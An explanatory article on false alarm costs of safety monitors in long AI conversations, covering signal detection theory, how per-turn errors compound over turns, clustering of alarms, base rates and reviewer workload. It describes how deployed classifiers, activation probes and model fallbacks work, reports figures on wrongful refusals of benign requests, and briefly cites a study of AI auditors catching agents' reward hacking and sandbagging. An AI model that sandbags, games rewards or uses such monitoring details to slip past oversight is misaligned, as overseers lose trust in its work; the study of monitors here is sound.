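# False alarm costs of safety monitors in long AI conversations

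## What a conversation monitor does and how its errors are counted

A conversation monitor is an automated system that scores an exchange between a person and an AI model for signs of harm and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The companies behind the large chatbots run such monitors on ordinary traffic. The harms include help with biological weapons or hacking, threats of violence, signs that a user may be suicidal and, more recently, actions by the AI model that the user never asked for. The response to an alert can range from a banner with a helpline number to a referral to the police.

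A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can miss something harmful, or it can raise an alert on something harmless, which is called a false alarm or false positive. Misses get most of the attention, but false alarms also matter because a user may lose an answer or a reviewer may spend hours reading harmless fiction. Many monitors run at every turn (one user message and the reply to it), and a conversation, the whole series of turns, can be very long.

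### One message through a monitor

Suppose a network administrator has spent an hour discussing her company's server security with a chatbot. On the twentieth turn, as part of her job, she uploads a log file and asks for a script to test whether an intruder could exploit a known flaw.

The monitor checks more than the administrator's message. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checks every user request and everything else the model reads, including memory, connected services, web search results and files, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Her log file alone could set off an alert. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, checks the model's replies as well as prompts and uploads. Earlier turns matter because a message that looks harmless alone can look different after what came before, as OpenAI points out in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). For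 suicide, self-harm and violence, OpenAI also uses context from earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes on those conversations, which a separate model writes and ChatGPT uses when a serious concern comes up. Context can also make a message look less harmful, as it does for the administrator's request, which looks much worse without the hour of conversation before it.

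The monitor then produces a score. It is usually a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a smaller AI system trained to detect particular requests or outputs, and its score may be an estimated probability that the text is harmful. Some monitors use less compute by reading the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply, instead of the text. In a recent Anthropic design, a probe of this kind screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier determines only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The administrator's request plainly concerns cybersecurity,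 so whether the reply to her is blocked depends on the slower check.

The monitor needs a rule for turning its score into a decision. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study about the simplest rule possible for large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The monitor compares the score with a fixed threshold at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses it. Their score measures safety, so the alarm goes off when it falls below the threshold, rather than when it rises above it as with the harm score used here. They suggest that the system might then halt the reply, call a stronger checker or bring in a human reviewer.

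Deployed products can respond to a flag in more ways. If the administrator is using one of Anthropic's recent Opus models, a flagged request may trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers and she sees a notice of the switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until she changes it back. Anthropic warns that the same safeguards may be triggered again even after she does, because the original request is still in the conversation. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked without a fallback. Where OpenAI uses activation classifiers, the reply pauses partway through while a second check runs, and resumes if that check finds nothing. A false alarm at the first stage might then delay her by a few seconds.

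Monitors can also trigger milder steps. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions steering the model's answer by adding instructions the user doesn't see. It also notes that several classifiers can run at once, each for a different type of harm. When a detection system separate from Claude finds signs of suicidal thoughts, it shows a banner with helplines. The most severe steps affect the user's account or involve people outside the conversation. OpenAI may send accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and in some cases to manual review, which can lead to anything from extra monitoring to a ban. Trained reviewers at OpenAI can dismiss a flag as low risk or escalate it, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It may also notify a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress.

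The chatbot can also decline a request without a monitor being involved. The two events may look the same to the user, so a count of a monitor's false alarms based on user complaints will include some of the model's own refusals. Anthropic's API returns both as a refusal, with a separate field that identifies the classifier if one fired.

### Four outcomes and two curves

Signal detection theory is the standard framework for counting these errors. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, Swets borrowed the idea from Second World War radar experts and adapted it to human decisions. It was combined with psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, and David Green and Swets wrote the classic account of the theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

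In the theory, a harmful case either raises an alert (a hit) or does not (a miss), and a harmless case either raises an alert (a false alarm) or does not (a correct rejection). Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. These two rates determine the other two. For example, the miss rate is one minus sensitivity.

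Any published error rate depends on the definition of "harmful". Anthropic's self-harm classifier, for example, flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide. When a novelist writing such fiction gets the helpline banner, the classifier has worked as designed, but the banner is a false alarm if the purpose is to find people in danger.

The monitor gives each message a score. Most harmless messages score low, but a few share enough vocabulary with an attack or a suicide note to score high. Harmful messages score higher on average, though some are bland enough to score low. On a plot, the two groups of scores form overlapping humps, and the threshold is a vertical line, with every message to its right raising an alert. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages to the right of the line, and the miss rate is the share of harmful messages to its left. Because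 the humps overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

In the simplest version, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the score separates harmful cases from harmless ones, regardless of where the threshold is set.

If a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 2 for harmful cases, each with a standard deviation of 1, then d′ is 2. A threshold of 1 is halfway between the means. About 16% of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above its mean, so about 16% of harmless cases raise an alert. By symmetry, the monitor misses about 16% of harmful cases and catches 84%. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms about sevenfold, to 2.3% of harmless cases, but the monitor then misses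 half of harmful cases because the threshold equals their mean score.

The monitor's ability is the same in those two settings, but its "accuracy" falls from 84% to 74% if we measure it by averaging the share of harmful cases caught with the share of harmless cases left alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example with people. Two people score 84% and 74% on a memory test for faces, even though their memories are equally good, because the second says "I've seen this one" more readily.

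To recover d′ from observed rates, the formula is

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the mean. At the lower threshold this gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and at the higher one 0 − (−2) = 2. The formula breaks down when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, and close to those extremes a handful of test cases can shift the result a lot.

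The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's sensitivity against its false alarm rate at every threshold. For the monitor above, as the threshold rises from 0 to 3, the curve passes through 98% sensitivity at 50% false alarms, 84% at 16%, 50% at 2.3%, and 16% at 0.13%. A useless monitor's curve is the diagonal, because it flags harmful and harmless messages at the same rate. The area under the curve is a common summary of performance. It is 0.5 for a useless monitor, 1 for a perfect one, and about 0.92 here. This measure doesn't require bell-shaped scores, but it includes performance at thresholds that no company would use on ordinary traffic, such as one that flags half of all harmless messages. A monitor can therefore have a large area under the curve and still perform poorly at low false alarm rates.

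### A better detector or a moved threshold

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which moves the monitor along the same curve and lets more harm through. It can also build a monitor with a larger d′, which has a higher curve. The last row below shows such a monitor, with harmful scores that have mean 3 instead of 2.

| d′ | Threshold | Sensitivity | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
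|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 2.3% |

Announcements of improved safeguards often leave it unclear which of these has happened, and the formula can help. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two of OpenAI's models with their safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 99% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. That looks like a large gain in safety at a modest price. Put the figures through the formula, however, and d′ comes to about 2.7 for the older system and 2.6 for the newer, which is no improvement at all. On this test the change looks like a lower threshold: wrongful refusals went from 1% to 4.7%, and the extra protection is roughly what the same detector would have bought at that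 price. (The test counts the model's own refusals together with blocks, and real scores need not be bell-shaped, so the comparison is rough.)

Another result in the same system card suggests the opposite. On OpenAI's biology prompts, without the monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, compared with 94.3% for Sol, but wrongly refused 2.2% of benign requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol. If an unsafe answer counts as a miss, d′ is about 3.9 for Sol and 4.9 for Astra. The exact size of that gain is unreliable because the safe-response rates are so close to 100%, but a change in threshold alone would not produce it.

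Catching more harm without raising more false alarms requires a better score. Schirmer and colleagues show this most clearly on mathematics problems, where the "harm" is a wrong answer. They compared a dedicated model that grades each step of the working with the generating model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra model. With the target false alarm rate near 30%, the grader caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the confidence score caught about half. No threshold on the confidence score would close that gap without more false alarms. Their tests on harmful content are less controlled because they come from two different datasets. In one, a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs. In the other, the general-purpose Llama Guard's detection rate stayed below 80% on multi-turn attacks.

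The right threshold depends on what an alert triggers. Anthropic sets a low one for its helpline banner. "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed," it explains in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, than miss someone who could use it. The user can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. The same threshold would be far too low for calling the police. The trade-off has an exact formula, which belongs with the discussion of how to choose a threshold.

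### What the two rates leave out

Sensitivity and the false alarm rate each describe only one hump. Neither gives the relative size of the humps, which the worked example did not cover. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. OpenAI gives no figure for it, but contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day with "much rarer cases" that need caution. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct. It is the number that matters to a reviewer looking at an alert, and it depends on both the monitor and the base rate.

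False alarm rates also need a unit. A per-turn false alarm rate is the share of harmless turns that raise an alert. A conversation false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations with at least one alert. Schirmer and colleagues use the conversation rate, counting a whole sequence as a false alarm if it crosses the threshold at any step. The two rates can differ widely for the same monitor at the same threshold. A 2.3% per-turn rate may seem tolerable for the administrator's single request, but that request was her twentieth turn, and the monitor had been running since the first. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, and a monitor may check the same conversation tens or hundreds of times.

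## How a small error rate per turn grows over a conversation

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on a share p of harmless turns, and that an alarm on one turn makes an alarm on another neither more nor less likely. A harmless turn then passes quietly with probability 1 − p, two turns with probability (1 − p)², and n turns with probability (1 − p)^n. The conversation false alarm rate is what remains:

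1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 2.3% per turn, the network administrator had a 37% chance of at least one false alarm by her twentieth turn. Lower per-turn rates only postpone the problem:

| Per-turn false alarm rate | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |

Most of the table follows from np, the average number of false alarms per conversation. When np is small, the conversation rate is almost equal to it. For example, 100 turns at 0.1% give an average of 0.1 alarms and a rate of 9.5%. As np grows, the rate falls further below it, because some conversations have several alarms while others have none. At an average of one alarm per conversation, the rate is 63%, whether that comes from 100 turns at 1% or 1,000 turns at 0.1%.

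To keep the false alarm rate at 1% per 100-turn conversation, a monitor can flag only about 0.01% of harmless turns, or one in 10,000. For the bell-curve monitor with a d′ of 2, that means a threshold of about 3.7, at which it catches only 4.3% of harmful turns. The better monitor, with a d′ of 3, catches 24%. These are the chances of catching a single dangerous answer. Harm that continues over several turns is easier to catch, and by the same formula the monitor with a d′ of 2 would detect harm lasting ten turns 36% of the time.

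### When the alarms fall on the same people

These calculations assume that alarms on different turns are independent, but real alarms are not. Without that assumption, the per-turn rate only loosely limits the conversation rate. The conversation rate can be no lower than the average per-turn rate, which it equals if all the alarms fall in the same few conversations, on every turn. It can be no higher than the number of turns times the per-turn rate (np). For 100 turns at a 1% per-turn rate, the conversation rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

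If 5% of a company's users have a 20% false alarm rate per turn, perhaps because they work in toxicology or write crime novels, and everyone else has a rate of zero, the average is still 1%. In a 100-turn conversation, a user in the first group is practically certain to set off the monitor and nobody else ever does, so 5% of conversations have a false alarm. If every turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% would. Both cases produce about 1,000 false alarms over 1,000 conversations, but here they fall in 50 conversations, about 20 in each, instead of being spread over 634, mostly one or two in each.

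Real users don't fall neatly into two groups. In the beta-binomial model, each user has a personal false alarm rate from a continuous range, typically with most users near zero and a few with high rates. Each of a user's turns triggers a false alarm with that probability, independently of the user's other turns. The model is named after the beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the rates vary across users, and the binomial distribution, which describes how many alarms each rate produces.

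The model has only two parameters: the average rate p, and a correlation ρ that is 0 when everyone has the same rate and rises towards 1 as the alarms concentrate in fewer people. After one alarm, the chance of an alarm on another turn by the same user is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, that is 10.9%. The chance is higher because the first alarm is evidence that the monitor tends to flag this user's messages, not because the alarm changed her. Turns without an alarm are evidence of the opposite, and if a user's first 100 turns raise none, her estimated rate falls to about 0.08%.

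| Pattern (average of 1% per turn) | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 6.8% | 21% | 35% |
| 20% for 5% of users, zero for the rest | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

For conversations of equal length and a given average error rate per turn, differences between users can only lower the share of conversations with a false alarm, because further alarms in a conversation that already has one don't add to that share. A low share may therefore mean that the monitor rarely errs, or that it errs constantly with a small group of users.

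False alarms in deployed systems do concentrate in this way. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology queries and expected many false positives among legitimate biology users. The safeguard could have blocked nearly every question from a biology student and none from a tax accountant.

Another safeguard in the same model, aimed at people developing rival language models, shows how an average over all traffic can hide the effect on particular users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests, a thousand times the overall share. They probably send much more than average, so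 the true figure could be far lower. These are also requests the safeguard was meant to catch, not false alarms. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company changed the safeguard within two days so that it triggered a switch to another model.

### Flagged text stays in the conversation

Alarms also repeat because a message that sets one off usually stays in the context (the text the model works from when it writes each reply), where the monitor can read it again along with the next message. A user who switches back after a fallback may therefore soon get another fallback, though Anthropic notes that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps.

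Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that after a classifier refusal, they must remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, or clear the conversation history. Otherwise, continuing "will result in continued refusals". Sending the same request to the same model again usually fails too. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1% of turns, a user who set off the monitor on turn 20 would have a 0.1% chance of setting it off again on turn 21, but if the flagged text is still in the conversation, a second alarm may be closer to certain.

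These repeats raise the per-turn rate but not the share of conversations affected, since a conversation with ten alarms counts once. An engineer who puts a per-turn rate from live logs, repeats included, into the formula will therefore overestimate that share. Testing the monitor on isolated messages removes the repeats, but it also removes any alarm that depends on earlier context.

A fallback to a weaker model can hide the damage in a different way. The weaker model stays selected, so one false alarm on turn 20 of a 100-turn conversation can send the remaining 80 turns to it as well, while the log may show only one alert. Suppose each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm and nobody switches back. In 100-turn conversations, the weaker model would then answer about 4.9% of all turns, roughly fifty times the per-turn false alarm rate.

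A run of alarms from one user could thus come from lingering text or from a subject that the monitor tends to flag, and the log may look much the same in either case. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, faced a similar problem when they studied users who questioned or disputed a chatbot's answers. Across 489,283 answers and the user messages that followed, users who did so once tended to do so again. Most of that pattern came from stable differences between conversations, and a smaller part came from the order of the turns.

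Nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for safety alarms. It would be useful because alarms with different causes need different remedies. Deleting a flagged message should stop the alarms caused by that message staying in the conversation, but it does little for a toxicologist, whose next question may trigger the monitor again.

### A test on difficult but harmless conversations

The best published numbers on clustering come from *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026), a study designed to find which user turns lead a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to read a whole conversation and mark those turns. To produce many of the training labels, they replaced a suspect turn with a neutral one, reran the rest of the conversation and checked whether the answers became safer.

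To measure how often the probe flags harmless turns, the researchers needed harmless conversations that look suspicious. They had advanced AI models write the user's side of 600 conversations, using language close to dangerous subjects but with no harmful aim, while another model wrote the replies. They kept the 587 conversations that a judge model confidently rated as harmless throughout, and used none of them in training.

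The probe marked 731 of the 3,683 user turns, or 19.8%. The conversations average 6.3 user turns, so if each turn had the same independent chance of being marked, about 75% of conversations, or some 440, would have at least one marked turn. The actual number was 248, or 42.2%, and those conversations averaged about three marked turns each.

The conversation rate is more than double the per-turn rate, which Subramanian and colleagues attribute partly to the accumulation of chances over several turns. It is also far below the rate expected if turns were independent, because marked turns cluster in the same conversations. A beta-binomial model that fits the two rates has a correlation of nearly 0.5 between turns in the same conversation. This figure is approximate because the model treats every conversation as having the average length. In that model, one marked turn raises the chance that any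 other turn in the conversation is marked from about 20% to nearly 60%.

The 19.8% figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the researchers built the conversations to be hard and the marks are guesses about where evidence lies, not alerts from a deployed monitor. A mark on a harmless turn would interrupt someone only if a company chose to act on it. The clustering seems more likely to carry over to ordinary traffic, since a deployed monitor also reads related messages in a shared context.

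MTAG-Probe has a separate output that classifies the whole conversation, and it was wrong on 120 of the 587 conversations (20.4%). That is less than half the error rate from flagging a conversation whenever any turn is marked, although the two outputs have different thresholds and purposes.

### From sessions to requests

Companies sometimes publish the error rate for a whole session and leave out the rate per request. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Turning the formula around gives the per-request rate behind a session rate s:

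p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n).

A 5% rate per session corresponds to about 0.5% per request if a session has 10 requests, or about 0.026% if it has 200. Anthropic did not say how many requests a typical session contains, so the published figure is compatible with either per-request rate.

The difference matters to anyone whose sessions are longer than average. If the 5% describes sessions of 10 requests, someone who makes 200 requests in one session has the equivalent of twenty such sessions, and her chance of at least one trigger is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the 5% describes sessions of 200 requests, her chance is 5%.

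Both conversions assume that alarms are independent, and they can be very inaccurate when alarms are clustered. In the example where 5% of users have all the alarms, 5% of 100-request sessions contain an alarm and 1% of requests trigger one. Converting that 5% session rate with the formula gives a per-request rate of 0.051%, about a twentieth of the actual rate. A session rate alone is therefore not enough to work out how many requests a safeguard interrupts.

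The 5% figure overstates false alarms in one respect, because it counts every trigger, including those on requests that Anthropic intended to block. It also predates changes to the safeguards. In late June, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August, it changed the biology safeguards, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. Anthropic did not give a new session rate in any of these statements.

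### Who has the long conversations

Most chatbot conversations are short. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, averages 2.52 turns per conversation. Only about 41% go beyond one turn, and 3.7% go beyond ten. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, at most about 0.25% of conversations like these would contain a false alarm.

Conversations in more recent collections are longer, and a few very long ones raise the averages. In the data that Biswas and Lin analysed, publicly shared ChatGPT conversations have a median of 3 exchanges and a mean of 7.5, while those with Google's Gemini have the same median and a mean of 11.2. On Perplexity, an AI search service, the median is 1. An exchange here is an answer followed by another user message, so the figures leave out conversations in which the user never wrote back. People may also be more likely to share long conversations.

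Conversations on companion apps, in which people talk to an AI friend or character, can run to hundreds of turns. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses transcripts that users of two such apps, Replika and Character.AI, donated to researchers. After very short transcripts and pure role-play were removed, 145 remained. The Character.AI transcripts have a median of 32 turns and a mean of 64.3. The Replika transcripts have a similar median, 30, but a mean of 563.7. About a third of the transcripts are from Replika, and they contain about four fifths of the turns.

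The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of median length and in one of mean length, assuming each turn independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

| Conversations | Median turns | Mean turns | Chance at median length | Chance at mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, shared | 3 | 7.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini, shared | 3 | 11.2 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Character.AI, donated | 32 | 64.3 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
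| Replika, donated | 30 | 563.7 | 3.0% | 43% |

The two Replika figures describe different people. A typical user would have a 3% chance of a false alarm, and the few with very long transcripts would have a much higher chance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found the same lopsided pattern in the chat histories of 130 companion-app users, which had a median of 47 turns and a mean of 439.

Conversations with an AI companion have no obvious end. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion over 430 days of use, or about 63 messages a day per person, counting both sides. If the two sides alternate, that is roughly 950 turns in a month of daily use. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, the user would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm each month, and the flagged message might stay in the companion's memory.

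Coding agents raise the number of checks in a less visible way, because an agent may make many tool calls, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web, before it answers a single message. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 conversations between software developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls. That is about 13 user messages and 111 tool calls per conversation. A monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate per check would raise a false alarm in 1.3% of conversations of that size if it ran once per user message, and in 12% if it also checked every tool call.

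Software generates some of the messages that a monitor treats as the user's. *TraceDance* (2026) examined recorded work by two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The user wrote about three quarters of the incoming messages in Claude Code but only 31% in OpenClaw, where the software around the model generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled prompts. An OpenClaw user who types three messages may therefore give a monitor ten or more chances to make an error.

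Long conversations are worst for people who also have a high false alarm rate per check. A developer with a 0.1% rate has about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in an average-sized coding conversation if the monitor checks every message and tool call. A security engineer who does the same amount of work, but whose subject raises her rate to 1%, has a 71% chance.

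## Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

The security engineer's 71% is the chance that harmless work will set off the monitor. A reviewer who opens an alert needs to know the monitor's precision, which is the share of its alerts that involve real harm. When harm is rare, precision can be very low even if both error rates look good.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate. A share bs of all cases are harmful and raise an alert, and a share (1 − b)f are harmless and raise one anyway. Precision is the harmful part of that total:

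precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With odds it becomes a single multiplication:

odds of harm after an alert = odds of harm before × s/f.

With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, s/f is 90, so an alert multiplies the odds of harm by 90. If harmful and harmless cases are equally common, an alert is almost certainly correct. If only one case in 10,000 is harmful, the odds of harm after an alert are still about 1 to 111.

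Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. This standard is hard to meet when a condition is rare, because predicting that nobody has it is already correct nearly all the time.

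In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the same reasoning to systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. In his medical example, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

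### A worked example with suicidal users

OpenAI has published estimates of how rare some kinds of distress are among its users. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a monitor checks each user once a week, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate (illustrative figures, not OpenAI's). Out of 100,000 users:

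| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| No such signs | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| All users | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

Precision is 135 out of 1,134, or about 12%. Roughly seven alerts in eight are false.

By Meehl and Rosen's standard, this monitor is worse than one that never raises an alert, because it makes 1,014 errors instead of 150. But this standard counts a missed suicidal user and an unnecessary helpline banner as equally bad, and almost nobody believes they are. An alert is also strong evidence, since it raises the chance that the user is in danger from 0.15% to 12%. A 12% chance is ample reason to show a banner, though not a good reason to call the police.

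The example also supports Axelsson's conclusion. Catching every suicidal user would raise the monitor's precision only to 13%, while keeping the detection rate at 90% and cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 57%.

Raising the threshold is the easy way to reduce false alarms. If the monitor's scores follow the bell curves described earlier, these rates imply a d′ of about 3.6. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.135% would then raise precision to 45% but lower sensitivity to 73%. Per 100,000 users, that means 864 fewer false alarms and 26 more missed users.

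OpenAI also gives estimates for other kinds of distress, and for messages as well as users. The table applies the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false alarm rate to each.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Precision per user | Share of messages | Precision per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 12% | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 5.9% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
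| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 12% | 0.03% | 2.6% |

The first message figure uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Precision is lower per message because even a user in distress sends many messages that show no sign of it.

### When the monitor checks every turn

The example so far assumes that the monitor checks each user only once. If each user instead has one 50-turn conversation that week, and the 1% false alarm rate applies independently to each turn, about 39.5% of harmless conversations will raise at least one false alarm. Even if the monitor catches every harmful conversation, 100,000 conversations will produce 150 correct alerts and about 39,400 false ones, counting each conversation once. Precision is below 0.4%. An alert now multiplies the odds of harm by only 2.5, so it is very weak evidence about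 the user.

Clustering makes this less bad. In the earlier example where 5% of users have all the false alarms, precision per conversation would be 2.9%.

If false alarms are independent from turn to turn, a company that wants even half of its flagged conversations to be harmful can allow a false alarm on only about one in 33,000 harmless turns.

### Uncertain base rates

All of these figures depend on the base rate, which is hard to measure. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them.

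The arithmetic shows why. The monitor in the first example flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the share who show signs of suicidal planning. An analyst who knows the monitor's error rates can correct for this:

base rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

With the correct false alarm rate, f = 1%, the formula gives the right answer, 0.15%. If the analyst wrongly believes that f is 1.1%, the formula gives 0.04%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point removes about three quarters of the suicidal users from the estimate. OpenAI gives no error rates for the system behind its figures, so it's hard to say how far off those figures might be.

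The correction works better for common problems. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had AI models audit AI agents' logs that human reviewers had already labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). They concluded that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem feasible where catching nearly every case is very important.

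If 1% of logs contained sandbagging, an auditor that catches 80% of those logs and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 5.75% of all logs, compared with 5% if there were no sandbagging. Only someone who knew the false alarm rate very precisely could tell from the overall flag rate whether any sandbagging had occurred. In the 1% case, only 14% of the flagged logs would contain sandbagging.

### Precision on someone else's traffic

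Many test sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. The monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful, but only 12% on OpenAI's weekly users.

Results varied among early testers of the free classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to find images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two companies probably had different base rates, but they also counted different things. The 72% excludes less confident flags, and a correct flag may not lead to a ban.

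OpenAI's comparison is cleaner because both classifiers were compared on the same kind of traffic. OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. That implies each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, and OpenAI reports "about twice". Since the number of abusive images found stayed roughly the same, this looks like a better detector and not just a higher threshold. But the ratio alone doesn't show how many flags are still false. A rise from 5% to 10% correct would leave nine in ten flags false, while a rise from 40% to 80% would leave one in five false.

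Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praise OpenAI for publishing details of the trade-off between precision and sensitivity, which few makers of safety classifiers have done. They point out that organisations need to know how well a classifier works to set thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers. An organisation that adopts the classifier should still recalculate precision for its own traffic.

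### From alerts to working hours

If a service has a million harmless conversations a day and its monitor falsely flags 1% of them, reviewers get 10,000 false alerts. At five minutes each, these take 833 hours to review, or about 104 eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

If 0.15% of the million conversations are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those, it raises about 11,300 alerts a day, which take 118 shifts to review. Reviewers spend about 42 minutes for each harmful conversation they find. If the 1% false alarm rate applied to each of 50 independent turns instead of to the whole conversation, they would spend about 22 hours per harmful conversation found, even if the monitor caught all of them and reviewers checked each flagged conversation only once.

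Suppose the company has 100 reviewers, who can handle 9,600 alerts a day. The backlog grows by about 1,700 alerts a day. After a month, about 52,000 alerts are waiting, and if reviewers read the oldest first, a new alert about a suicidal user waits more than five days. The backlog keeps growing until the company hires more reviewers, raises the threshold or discards alerts. The company could also ask reviewers to work faster, but people who see mostly false alarms already tend to pay less attention to each one.

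A team that can barely keep up will have delays too, because alerts don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queue model, one reviewer handles alerts that arrive at random, and reviews vary in length but take five minutes on average. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average alert waits 20 minutes. At 95% it waits 95 minutes, and at 99% it waits more than eight hours. Large teams with a shared queue have much shorter waits, but these also climb steeply near full capacity.

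Ranking alerts by score helps the same number of reviewers find more harmful conversations. Suppose the company has only about 25 reviewers, enough to read about a fifth of the 11,300 alerts. If they read alerts in order of arrival, they will find about 290 of the 1,350 harmful conversations that the monitor caught. If they start with the highest scores, and the scores follow the same bell curves as before, they will find about 1,090.

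Some tools already produce such a ranking. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, Google's Content Safety API gives each image a review priority that is higher when abuse is more likely. For conversations, likelihood alone is a poor guide because it can put a probable but trivial violation ahead of a possible threat to someone's life. Ranking also leaves some harmful conversations unread. In the example, nobody opens the alerts for about 260 of them, so in practice the monitor might as well have missed them.

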